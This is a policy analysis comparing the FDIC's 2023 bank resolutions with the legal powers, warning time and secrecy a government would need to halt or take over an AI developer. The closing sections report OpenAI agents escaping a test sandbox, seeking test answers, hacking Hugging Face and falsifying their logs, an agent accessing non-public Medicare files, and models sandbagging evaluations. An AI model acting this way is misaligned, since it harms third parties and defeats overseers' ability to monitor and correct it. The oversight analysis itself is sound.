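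Other banks are paying for the exception through a special charge collected over eight quarters. The FDIC reduced the last payment, due in early 2026, to avoid collecting more than the estimated loss (FDIC, 2025).

By these figures, uninsured depositors stood to lose roughly 10 percent of their money. At the end of 2022 the two banks had about $230 billion of uninsured deposits. Customers withdrew around $60 billion in the runs before the closures, presumably most of it uninsured, which would leave about $170 billion to bear the $16.7 billion loss. Most companies could survive losing a tenth of their cash, but over the weekend nobody could tell them how much they would lose or when they would get the rest.

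The FDIC ran short of cash. As receiver, it had to borrow from the Federal Reserve at a penalty rate and took nearly nine months to repay the loans in full, according to the 2025 FDIC speech by Travis Hill, who now heads the agency. It could have borrowed more cheaply against the failed banks' assets from the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender, but it needed six months to arrange the first such deal. Hill wanted the FDIC to be able to arrange these deals much faster next time.

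### The FDIC's own weaknesses

Some of the 28 vacancies among the 97 posts in the branch that plans large resolutions were new jobs that the FDIC had not had time to fill. It had approved 13 of the branch's posts only in December 2022, according to the inspector general's December 2024 report. But the whole large-bank division had had fewer staff than authorized every year since its creation in 2019. At the end of 2023, after the bank failures and despite the FDIC's aim to halve vacancies that year, the division had 285 people for 369 posts, a larger gap than a year earlier.

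A draft staffing estimate from 2022 found that the FDIC was 66 people short of what it needed to carry out a large resolution. The shortage included 26 people for dealing with the press and public, 23 for keeping the bank's operations going and 10 for managing the resolution. The actual shortage may have been smaller, because the estimate did not make clear whether it counted staff who could come from other divisions. It may also have been larger, because the drafters had not yet estimated how many people were needed to handle depositors' and creditors' claims, a number they expected to be large.

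The written guides had 35 high-priority gaps. They had no method for estimating a bridge bank's value, and the FDIC's model of a receivership's expenses might not work for a large bank. Managers had decided that these gaps would not prevent a resolution and could wait for the next annual review, but the three banks failed before then. The staff who normally close small banks were mostly unfamiliar with the guides, so they used their own procedures.

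Some of this caused trouble during the closures. The two divisions duplicated each other's work and sent the failed banks' employees several requests for the same data. An "executive lead" was supposed to direct the resolution, but some FDIC staff did not know who that was or what that person could decide. The FDIC had planned to hire outsiders for the boards of the bridge banks but had no time to find them, so its own officials served. Some of them said that training would have helped. An online course for the job had been on the FDIC's internal website since 2018, but nobody had told these officials in advance that they might need it.

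The most important gap in the FDIC's working control was in technology. Its methods for securing a failed bank's computer systems could not be scaled up to a large bank. At a small bank, a few specialists can find the important systems and take charge of who has access. SVB had thousands of employees, many of whom could work from home, and presumably far more systems than a small team could check in a weekend. The FDIC's large-bank division had no written procedures for its own computer staff during a resolution, and in March 2023 those staff were unsure what to do. The FDIC relied on the banks' own systems and employees, which worked because the employees stayed and had no quarrel with the agency. Reuters reported on the first weekend that the FDIC had offered SVB's staff 45 days of employment at one and a half times their salary. FDIC officials counted the later retention packages for bridge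 bank employees among the successes of 2023. If a few system administrators had refused to help or had worked against the new management, the FDIC would have had no tested way to replace them at that scale.

Other preparations also worked. On Saturday the lawyers could work from updated charter documents, and from templates that an FDIC committee had overseen. Through its executive search programme, the FDIC quickly found a chief executive for each bridge bank. It also had help from a crisis communications firm. Staff had made these preparations without knowing which bank would fail, so the short warning did little to reduce their usefulness.

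The FDIC's preparations for individual banks were much weaker. Signature had never filed a resolution plan, because its first was not due until June 2023. The FDIC had suspended the requirement in November 2018 while it considered changes to the rules, and lifted the suspension for the largest banks in January 2021. Without the suspension, SVB would probably have filed its first plan in 2019 and Signature in 2021.

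In November 2022, FDIC staff held an exercise about Signature in which they discussed three questions but did not simulate a closure. They concluded that liquidation was the likely outcome because so many of the bank's deposits were uninsured. The same month, a senior official told an FDIC advisory committee that a large regional bank would probably fail through a run, and quickly. The FDIC had foreseen roughly what happened, but its guides were still based on having months to choose people and assign their roles.

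### What has changed since

Two of the 11 recommendations in the inspector general's 2024 report were still open on 1 November 2026, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Unimplemented Recommendations* (2026). One was for the committee on staffing and technology, and the other was for a training programme for the people who would carry out a large resolution. The inspector general keeps a recommendation on the list until auditors have checked the evidence, so the FDIC may have done more of this work than the list shows.

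The nine closed recommendations include filling the gaps in the guides, rewriting the FDIC's internal plan for each large bank in a fuller format, and deciding which division does what. The FDIC also had to establish regular joint exercises, which an earlier list from its Office of Inspector General still showed as unfinished. Frequent exercises should reduce the confusion over roles that slowed FDIC staff in 2023.

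Hill described further changes in his 2025 speech. The FDIC has trained reserve staff from other divisions to help with a large failure and updated its most important contracts. It has also adapted some of its computer systems, mainly those for customer service and asset management, to handle large failures. The faster cost model and the effort to attract more bidders should also help if another bank fails with a day's warning. Hill did not list procedures for securing a failed bank's computers among the improvements.

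Meanwhile, the FDIC has lost many of the people who would do the work. Its staff fell from more than 6,300 to just over 5,000 during 2025, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). The division that handles most failures lost 22 percent of its staff, and 28 percent of those who remained could retire in 2026. The large-bank division lost more than 20 percent, with significant losses in the branch that was 28 people short in 2023. Better guides and a trained reserve make up for some of this, but the reserve comes from the same smaller staff, and the two unfinished recommendations are about staffing and training.

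Contractors could fill some of the gaps if the FDIC can hire them in time. In 2023 its staff did not follow all emergency purchasing procedures for two contracts connected with the failures, according to Reg Report's *Proper contract oversight thwarted by agency’s lack of compliance with own policies* (2025). The inspector general also found that the FDIC had agreements with too few financial advisers and had not settled prices with them in advance. In November 2026 the FDIC still had to set up regular checks that enough of these advisers would be available. Separate recommendations on valuing a large bank's assets in a crisis were also open.

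Nobody has yet tested the reforms on a large bank. Since First Republic failed, the largest US banks to fail have been Republic First and United Fidelity, each with about $6 billion in assets, and the OCC had been issuing formal orders against United Fidelity for weeks before closing it. The FDIC Office of Inspector General was still examining how the agency had marketed the three large banks that failed in 2023, according to its *Ongoing Work* (2026). That review may settle whether better preparation could have produced an acceptable bid for SVB on the first weekend.

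## What legal authority could be used against an AI developer, and how quickly

A bank needs a charter to do business and deposit insurance to attract customers, and it accepts both on the condition that the government may close it. As of late 2026, no US developer of advanced AI is under a comparable rule. A company needs no federal licence to train or sell an AI model, so no agency has a licence to revoke, and no official can appoint a receiver on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

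President Donald Trump's executive order on AI, issued in early June 2026, rejected licensing. Instead, developers may voluntarily give the government access to new models before release, under a 30-day procedure described in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump, which *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists among that month's voluntary measures. State laws on the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53, deal mainly with transparency, audits and incident reports.

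### Laws written for other purposes

The government could still act against an AI developer under existing laws, though Congress wrote none of them for this.

| Route | What it permits | Who decides | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Ordering priority work, demanding information | The president, usually through a department | Hours to three weeks |
| Export controls | Stopping foreign access to a model | Commerce Department | On notice to the company |
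| Emergency economic powers | Freezing property or banning deals with a foreign connection | The president | When the order says, often at once |
| Search and seizure warrant | Entering premises, copying or removing evidence | A judge, at the request of prosecutors | Within hours |
| Court-appointed receiver | Running the company | A judge, in a lawsuit | The same day in an emergency |
| EU AI Act | Restricting or withdrawing a model in the European Union | European Commission | Probably weeks or months |

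The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders when necessary for national defence. Commerce Department rules normally give the company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject such an order, and as little as six hours in some emergencies. A company may refuse to supply something it doesn't normally sell, so an AI developer could argue that it doesn't sell a version of its model without safeguards. President Joe Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report safety-test results. The act is poorly suited to stopping a developer's work. Officials might place defence orders that took up all of a developer's computing capacity, leaving none for training a new model, but this would be a very broad use of the act.

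Export controls can stop a model faster. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence to export a product, without publishing a rule first. In August 2022 it used such letters to immediately halt sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. The controls cover only exports, but these include giving technology to foreign nationals inside the United States.

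The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. But he can't use the act to run an American company, and it exempts most exchanges of information. In September 2020 a federal judge relied on that exemption to block a ban on new downloads of TikTok, hours before it was due to start. An AI developer whose product mostly writes text would probably try the same argument.

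Federal agents can enter a data centre on the same day a judge signs a search warrant. They need probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, and they may take only what the warrant describes. A seizure can still shut a business down. When the Justice Department seized the web addresses of the file-sharing company Megaupload in January 2012, the service went offline the same day. But agents have no authority to keep a business running with what they have seized.

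Only a court-appointed receiver would put someone new in charge of the whole company. Judges normally appoint one to protect investors or creditors. In February 2009 a federal court in Dallas appointed a receiver for the companies of Allen Stanford, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accused of a multibillion-dollar fraud. The receiver had control of the offices within about a day. To have one appointed for an AI developer, someone would first need a lawsuit in which the judge could appoint a receiver, and would then have to persuade the judge that no milder order would be enough. Florida has asked for a milder order, which would bar OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

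The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose AI models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It normally has to give the developer at least 10 working days to respond, but it can skip this in an urgent case. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The order would apply to the European market, so the developer could keep training and using the model in California.

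### The steel seizure of 1952

On the evening of 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer had legal control by midnight. Truman could seize the industry overnight because almost nothing inside the mills had to change. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to run the mills as managers for the government, and the workers kept taking the same orders from the same people.

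The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. The next day another judge refused to suspend the seizure, but on 29 April a federal district judge, David Pine, ruled it illegal. An appeals court put his ruling on hold a day later. On 2 June the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. The first ruling against Truman took 21 days and the final one took 55.

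At the time, the Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking private property, but Truman's lawyers told the court that it was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Congress let that part of the act lapse in 1953.

A president who seized an AI developer by executive order would face the same objection. The courts might well be quicker than in 1952, as the TikTok ruling suggests, but they would have more trouble undoing the damage than they would with a steel mill. A judge can order officials to return model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model, but can't easily make sure that nobody has kept a copy.

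### Government pressure in 2026

In the first big dispute of 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to agree. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

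Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation under procurement law. The company sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended both measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute.

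The government acted within three days of its ultimatum, but mainly as a customer. It could stop buying Claude and make other contractors nervous about using it. It did not get a model without the two restrictions, or carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

In June, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Anthropic said the government believed it had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review adds that Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the problem, which Anthropic considered too limited to justify the restriction. The government lifted the controls before the end of July, after informal negotiations.

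Export controls deal with foreign access, but Fable 5 went offline for everyone, probably because the operator of a service open to the public can't reliably tell which users are foreign nationals.

The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to slow the release of a new model, GPT-5.6. The request seems to have had no formal order behind it, and it also ended in informal talks. Thomas thinks neither the developers nor the government considers this improvised approach a success.

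The 2026 cases show that the government can get a model withdrawn quickly if the developer complies. Anthropic's own staff switched off Fable 5 on the company's systems, so officials did not need passwords or have to find servers. Nobody yet knows what would happen if a developer ignored an export-control order, but its managers would risk prison, which gives them a strong reason to comply.

### Bills that would let the government stop a model

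Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July would replace this improvisation with a formal power. The more detailed one, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

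The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would bind the developer as soon as it was served. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and worked with the developer on the suspended activity, presumably including a cloud company that rents computers to the developer. The order would cover modified versions of the model too.

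A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making a new finding. Courts could hear only constitutional claims until the order became final, so a developer might have to keep a model switched off for six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. In 1952 the steel companies won their first favourable ruling in about three weeks.

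The fine would be up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order would also face up to 10 years in prison, which is probably the stronger deterrent for a company with billions in revenue.

The bill would also take some power away from the government, because its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials again used export controls to force a model offline for that reason, the developer could ask a court to stop them.

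The other bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain serious incidents. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

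Lieu's bill would also require large developers to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, much as the FDIC's Part 370 rule makes the largest banks prepare their own systems in advance. But the developer would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers, though it could check compliance afterwards through audits and inspections.

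Both bills have sponsors from each party, and parts of the industry accept the principle. Anthropic has proposed a testing system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. OpenAI's plan would require government tests before release, but, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluators could not block a release. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

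The main obstacle to new AI legislation is Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Also in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, but Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) notes that they will have too few votes to end a Senate filibuster or override a veto.

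Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already rewriting her bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her 19 November outline would let stricter state laws survive. This will make it harder to win over technology companies that want a single national standard.

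### Proposals to take over a developer

Neither bill would put the government in charge of a company. The few proposals that come closer mostly concern developers that run out of money.

The most explicit proposal is New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a think tank's plan to convert failed AI companies into public utilities. The government would pay only for tangible infrastructure and proven intellectual property. Shareholders who had bet on rapid growth would lose their money, and a levy on the industry would fund the process. The plan treats the largest AI and computing providers as too important to liquidate, much as regulators treat the largest banks. It would not cover a developer that had a dangerous model but plenty of cash.

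*Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) describes a nonbinding resolution of 28 October by House Democrats Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California, who want failing AI companies to enter bankruptcy rather than receive a special rescue. Bankruptcy would be a poor way to take control of a model away from a company's managers, because in a reorganization they usually stay in charge under a judge's supervision.

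A few politicians have considered public ownership for other reasons. A draft bill by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far more capable than humans. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning. Trump has shown interest in the government owning shares in leading developers. A minority stake would give officials influence over a board, but it wouldn't let them give orders to staff as the FDIC does on the night it closes a bank.

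### Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress has designed a quick and secret takeover process for financial companies that are not banks. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the FDIC could not take it over because it was not an insured bank. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed two years later, allows the government to put a failing financial company into FDIC receivership when ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system.

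The process usually starts with written recommendations from the Federal Reserve's governors and the FDIC's board, each approved by a two-thirds vote, as with the systemic risk exception. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then find that the company is in default or in danger of it, that its failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private alternative would prevent the default.

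The Secretary then notifies the company. If its board consents, the FDIC becomes receiver at once. The law protects directors who consent in good faith from lawsuits by shareholders or creditors over that decision, so they have little personal reason to refuse.

If the board refuses, the Secretary files a petition under seal with the federal district court in Washington. The judge holds a confidential hearing, where the company may contest only whether it is a financial company and whether it is in default or in danger of default. The judge can reject the Secretary's conclusions on these points only if they are arbitrary and capricious, meaning they have no reasonable basis. The petition is granted automatically if the court hasn't ruled within 24 hours of receiving it. The company can appeal within 30 days, but no court may suspend the receivership in the meantime.

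Anyone who recklessly discloses the Secretary's decision or the court case faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The confidentiality agreements that bidders for a failing bank sign carry no such penalty.

If the officials had prepared their recommendations in advance, they could complete the remaining steps in a weekend. This is an estimate from the text of the law, because no government has used Title II. Several states challenged it in court, but in 2015 a federal appeals court dismissed their claim because they had not shown that the law had harmed them, so it did not decide whether the 24-hour procedure was constitutional.

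As it stands, Title II can't be used against an AI developer. It covers only financial companies, and a company counts as financial only if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities. Leading AI developers earn their money from software and computing.

### What a similar law for AI would have to define

A law modelled on Title II would first have to define which companies it covers. One possible definition is the FRONTIER Act's top category, which covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years that have also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That would be fairly easy to apply to a company that only makes AI. But Google's AI laboratory belongs to a group that also runs a search engine and a video site, so Congress would have to decide whether a receiver could take the laboratory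 alone.

The law would also need a ground for acting that a judge could check in a day. A judge can use a company's debts and cash to assess whether it is about to default. Khan notes that experts have no agreed method for measuring whether a developer could lose control of a model, so a judge would have much less evidence to assess and would probably defer to the government.

Title II requires two bodies to agree before the Treasury Secretary acts, but Thomas writes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The Supreme Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case. An AI law that relied on two ordinary agencies would offer less protection than Title II seems to, because the president could dismiss the heads of both.

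Congress would also have to choose a receiver. The FDIC struggled with the large banks that failed in 2023 despite decades of practice, and no federal agency has ever run an AI developer. The FRONTIER Act would only need officials to write and enforce orders, but the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that it hardly sets up an agency even for that.

The law would also have to specify whether the receiver could stop a training run, keep serving customers, or copy or destroy the model weights. It would need to let the receiver override contracts with cloud companies, as the FDIC can override a bank's contracts, because a developer that rents its computers could otherwise lose access to them when control changed.

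Compensation could be the largest expense. When the FDIC takes over a bank that has run out of capital, the bank's shares are worth little or nothing, but a leading AI developer might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars when a receiver took over. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the owners would claim that the takeover was such a taking. A short suspension would be easier to defend against that claim than the sale or destruction of a model.

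### Abuse and due process

A government could abuse such a law to punish a company it disliked or to get hold of a model it wanted. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the judge in San Francisco found that officials had probably retaliated against the company, even though they had only procurement law to work with. With a takeover law, they might have removed the people who were refusing them.

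Supporters could reply that officials already have strong and poorly defined powers, as the Fable 5 case showed, and that a specific law would limit those powers. The law could forbid the government to use a seized model for anything other than the receivership, require a judge's approval before anyone copied the weights, and end the receivership automatically after a few weeks. These limits would help only if officials obeyed them and courts could enforce them in time. A government acting in bad faith could do a lot with a leading model's weights in a week, so the rule on copying probably matters more than the time limit.

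The due process objection is that a company can't defend itself in a day against technical evidence it has never seen. The usual answer is for the government to act first and hold a full hearing soon afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this for financial institutions in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), after federal officials took over a California savings and loan association without a prior hearing. The court called the procedure drastic but pointed to the delicate nature of such institutions and the long custom of supervising them this way. It also held that the association could not enjoy the benefits of the law that had created it while attacking that law's conditions.

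An AI developer could answer that it has no such history and never accepted such conditions. Congress could persuade developers to accept them by offering something in return, as it does for banks with deposit insurance. It could offer federal contracts or limits on liability for accidents. Thomas suggests making government purchases depend on compliance with safety standards, which would be a start, though a developer with enough private customers could decline to sell to the government.

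Another objection is that a takeover might be unnecessary. An order to stop a model is quicker, costs the owners less and leaves the weights where they are. Such an order worked in June 2026. The case for a receiver is strongest when managers refuse to obey, or when they try to comply but can't because they no longer control their systems. In the second case, though, a receiver would have the same trouble getting orders carried out. The Cairo Review raises a different problem with government intervention, which is that customers who fear Washington may switch off an American model have a reason to use a Chinese one whose weights they can download and run themselves.

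## Warning time and secrecy when the target is an AI developer

To take over an AI developer under any law, a government would first need a reason to act and time to prepare. Bank regulators usually have both, because examiners already have the bank's books and the capital rules give them a rough deadline. No agency examines AI developers this way. In two of the best-documented incidents of 2026, governments learned what a developer's systems had done only afterwards.

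### Looking for a trigger

The closest equivalent in AI to a bank's capital ratio is a capability threshold, where a developer states in advance what a model would have to be able to do before the company must add safeguards or hold it back. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set the thresholds. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

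A developer thus writes its own trigger and decides whether a model has reached it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken the California law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model by not following its own framework. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Bank regulators also argue with banks about numbers, but they can revalue the loans themselves and act on the result, as the OCC may have done at United Fidelity.

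Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure modelled on international bank rules, which require more capital from banks with riskier assets:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that can't act by itself, to 1, for the most autonomous system yet seen in the industry. Reach estimates, on the same scale, how many other systems and users the model could affect. As the score rose, the developer would have to isolate the model more strictly, deploy it more slowly or accept more independent testing.

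Suppose a model has 100 units of training compute and an autonomy of 0.9. In a closed test environment, with a reach of 0.01, it scores 0.9. With a reach of 0.5 it scores 45, or 50 times as much, although the model hasn't changed. Mehta would recalculate the score whenever the reach changed, and would never let a powerful model's reach count as zero. Recalculating only works if someone notices that the reach has changed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a model that should have had no internet access, and the company took more than a week to discover that the model had got out.

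The tests can also mislead. Mehta cites research in which models recognized that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, so a developer could report a falsely reassuring score in good faith. Mehta also proposes a simpler trigger that would tighten the controls as soon as a single test result exceeded an agreed level. That would come closest to the 2 percent rule for banks, but the whole scheme is a proposal for a voluntary pilot.

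### What governments receive directly

California receives more information from AI developers than any other US authority. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. They also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are useful in the way a bank's quarterly report is, because they cover models the public can't yet see. But developers make these assessments themselves, and the state has no examiners to check them.

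The law, as published by Counsel Stack, allows the state to share incident reports with the federal government and exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Officials could therefore learn of a problem without alerting anyone else, much as bank examiners do.

The duty to report covers few incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that it applies only when an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety evaluations like those OpenAI was running in July. A state official told lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the July attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

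No federal agency has even this much. According to Mehta, neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor the government's AI testing centre has a mandate to collect incident reports. The European Union requires reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, but its rules largely exclude tools that a company builds only for its own use. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and wants California to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

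Outside evaluators see more, but the developer sets the terms. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the July attack under limits that a bank examiner would not accept. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out May, when OpenAI first saw irregular activity. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

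| Source of information | Who receives it directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The public | The developer sets and interprets them |
| Critical incident reports | California | They cover only severe harm, and not evaluations |
| Summaries of internal risk assessments | California | The developer makes the assessment |
| Models offered for testing before release | Federal government | The developer can decline |
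| Outside evaluators' findings | The developer | The developer decides what they may study |

California may soon get more information about AI developers. Two laws signed on 9 September create a register of AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An executive order nine days later raised the possibility of stationing state-approved verifiers inside the leading companies. On 18 November the governor published recommendations that include independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

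### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents escaped the test environment, looked for the answers to the test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July.

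Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, it identified its agents as the likely source, and it told the public the next day.

There had been earlier signs. OpenAI writes in its technical report that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal server. They took the server offline, closed the gaps they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

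If OpenAI had told a government about the 27 June alert the same day, officials would have had 14 days before the attack. Reporting the 5 July discovery the same day would have left them six. Both are longer than the one to four days the FDIC had for the large failures of 2023, so the information existed early enough to be useful.

It is less clear that anyone would have used this information. The June alert reported strange network traffic during a test that was meant to involve hacking, and OpenAI's own specialists saw no reason to stop. An official who knew less about the system would probably have trusted their judgement. Information was also poorly shared within the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July server problem did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had noticed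 in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

### The Medicare files

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened files that weren't public. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, probably by mistake.) OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

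OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. The company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, about four weeks later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email came 84 days after the first access.

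The government then lost time too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the email the following afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office was told on 19 September. Officials weren't confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay but also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

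### Comparing the intervals

| Event | When officials had notice | Warning before the event |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank closes, 10 March 2023 | 9 March | 1 day |
| Signature Bank closes, 12 March 2023 | 10 March | 2 days |
| First Republic closes, 1 May 2023 | 27 April | 4 days |
| Agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | By 21 July | None (notice up to 10 days after it began) |
| Agent opens Medicare files, 18 June 2026 | 10 September | None (notice after 84 days) |

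For Hugging Face, 21 July is the latest possible date. OpenAI says it also spoke to law enforcement and other authorities, and it may have done so before its public announcement.

The comparison shows a difference in what the authorities can see, though it isn't exact, because regulators choose when to close a bank and nobody chose the date of these incidents. When depositors run on a bank, its cash balance falls the same day, and its supervisors are already asking for that figure. A developer may have to search old records to learn that one of its agents broke into something. Those records may be unreliable, since the July agents falsified parts of their own activity logs.

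Both incidents involved the same company, and neither was nearly serious enough to justify a takeover. A real emergency might be more obvious, or it might come from a system that was better at hiding its actions, so these intervals are a weak guide to the next case.

Some of the delay would be easy to remove. The FDIC's supervisors know which colleagues to call about a failing bank, while OpenAI's warning to Australia sat in a public inbox. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had recommended a telephone line staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency. It described a hypothetical developer whose worried employees didn't know whom in government to contact. SB 53 now protects whistleblowers, but they still need to reach someone who understands their report.

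### Who would have to know

When the FDIC prepares to close a bank, it keeps the plan from depositors and the press, but the bank's managers know and help. With an AI developer, the government might have to keep the plan from the managers too, and would then lose its best source of information about the company's computers, contracts and key staff.

No government has taken over an AI developer, so the number of people involved can only be inferred from bank closures. The agency in charge would need lawyers, technical staff and the approval of senior officials, probably including the White House. If the law required a court order, a judge and a few court employees would see the petition, even under seal. Many developers run their models in cloud companies' data centres, and the government would need help from someone at each company. If the developer had important computers abroad, an allied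 government would also have to know.

Some cloud companies own shares in the AI developers that rent their machines, and some sell competing models. Unlike a bidder for a failed bank, a cloud company doesn't depend on a regulator's approval, so it has less reason to keep a planned takeover secret.

The government would also need contractors who could operate a leading developer's systems, and most people with that knowledge work for a developer or recently did. Officials, researchers and company staff often know one another. One contributor to the California report that Ziosi helped write has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Such people may be discreet, but if a few of them were asked to keep the next weekend free, they could infer a good deal about the plan.

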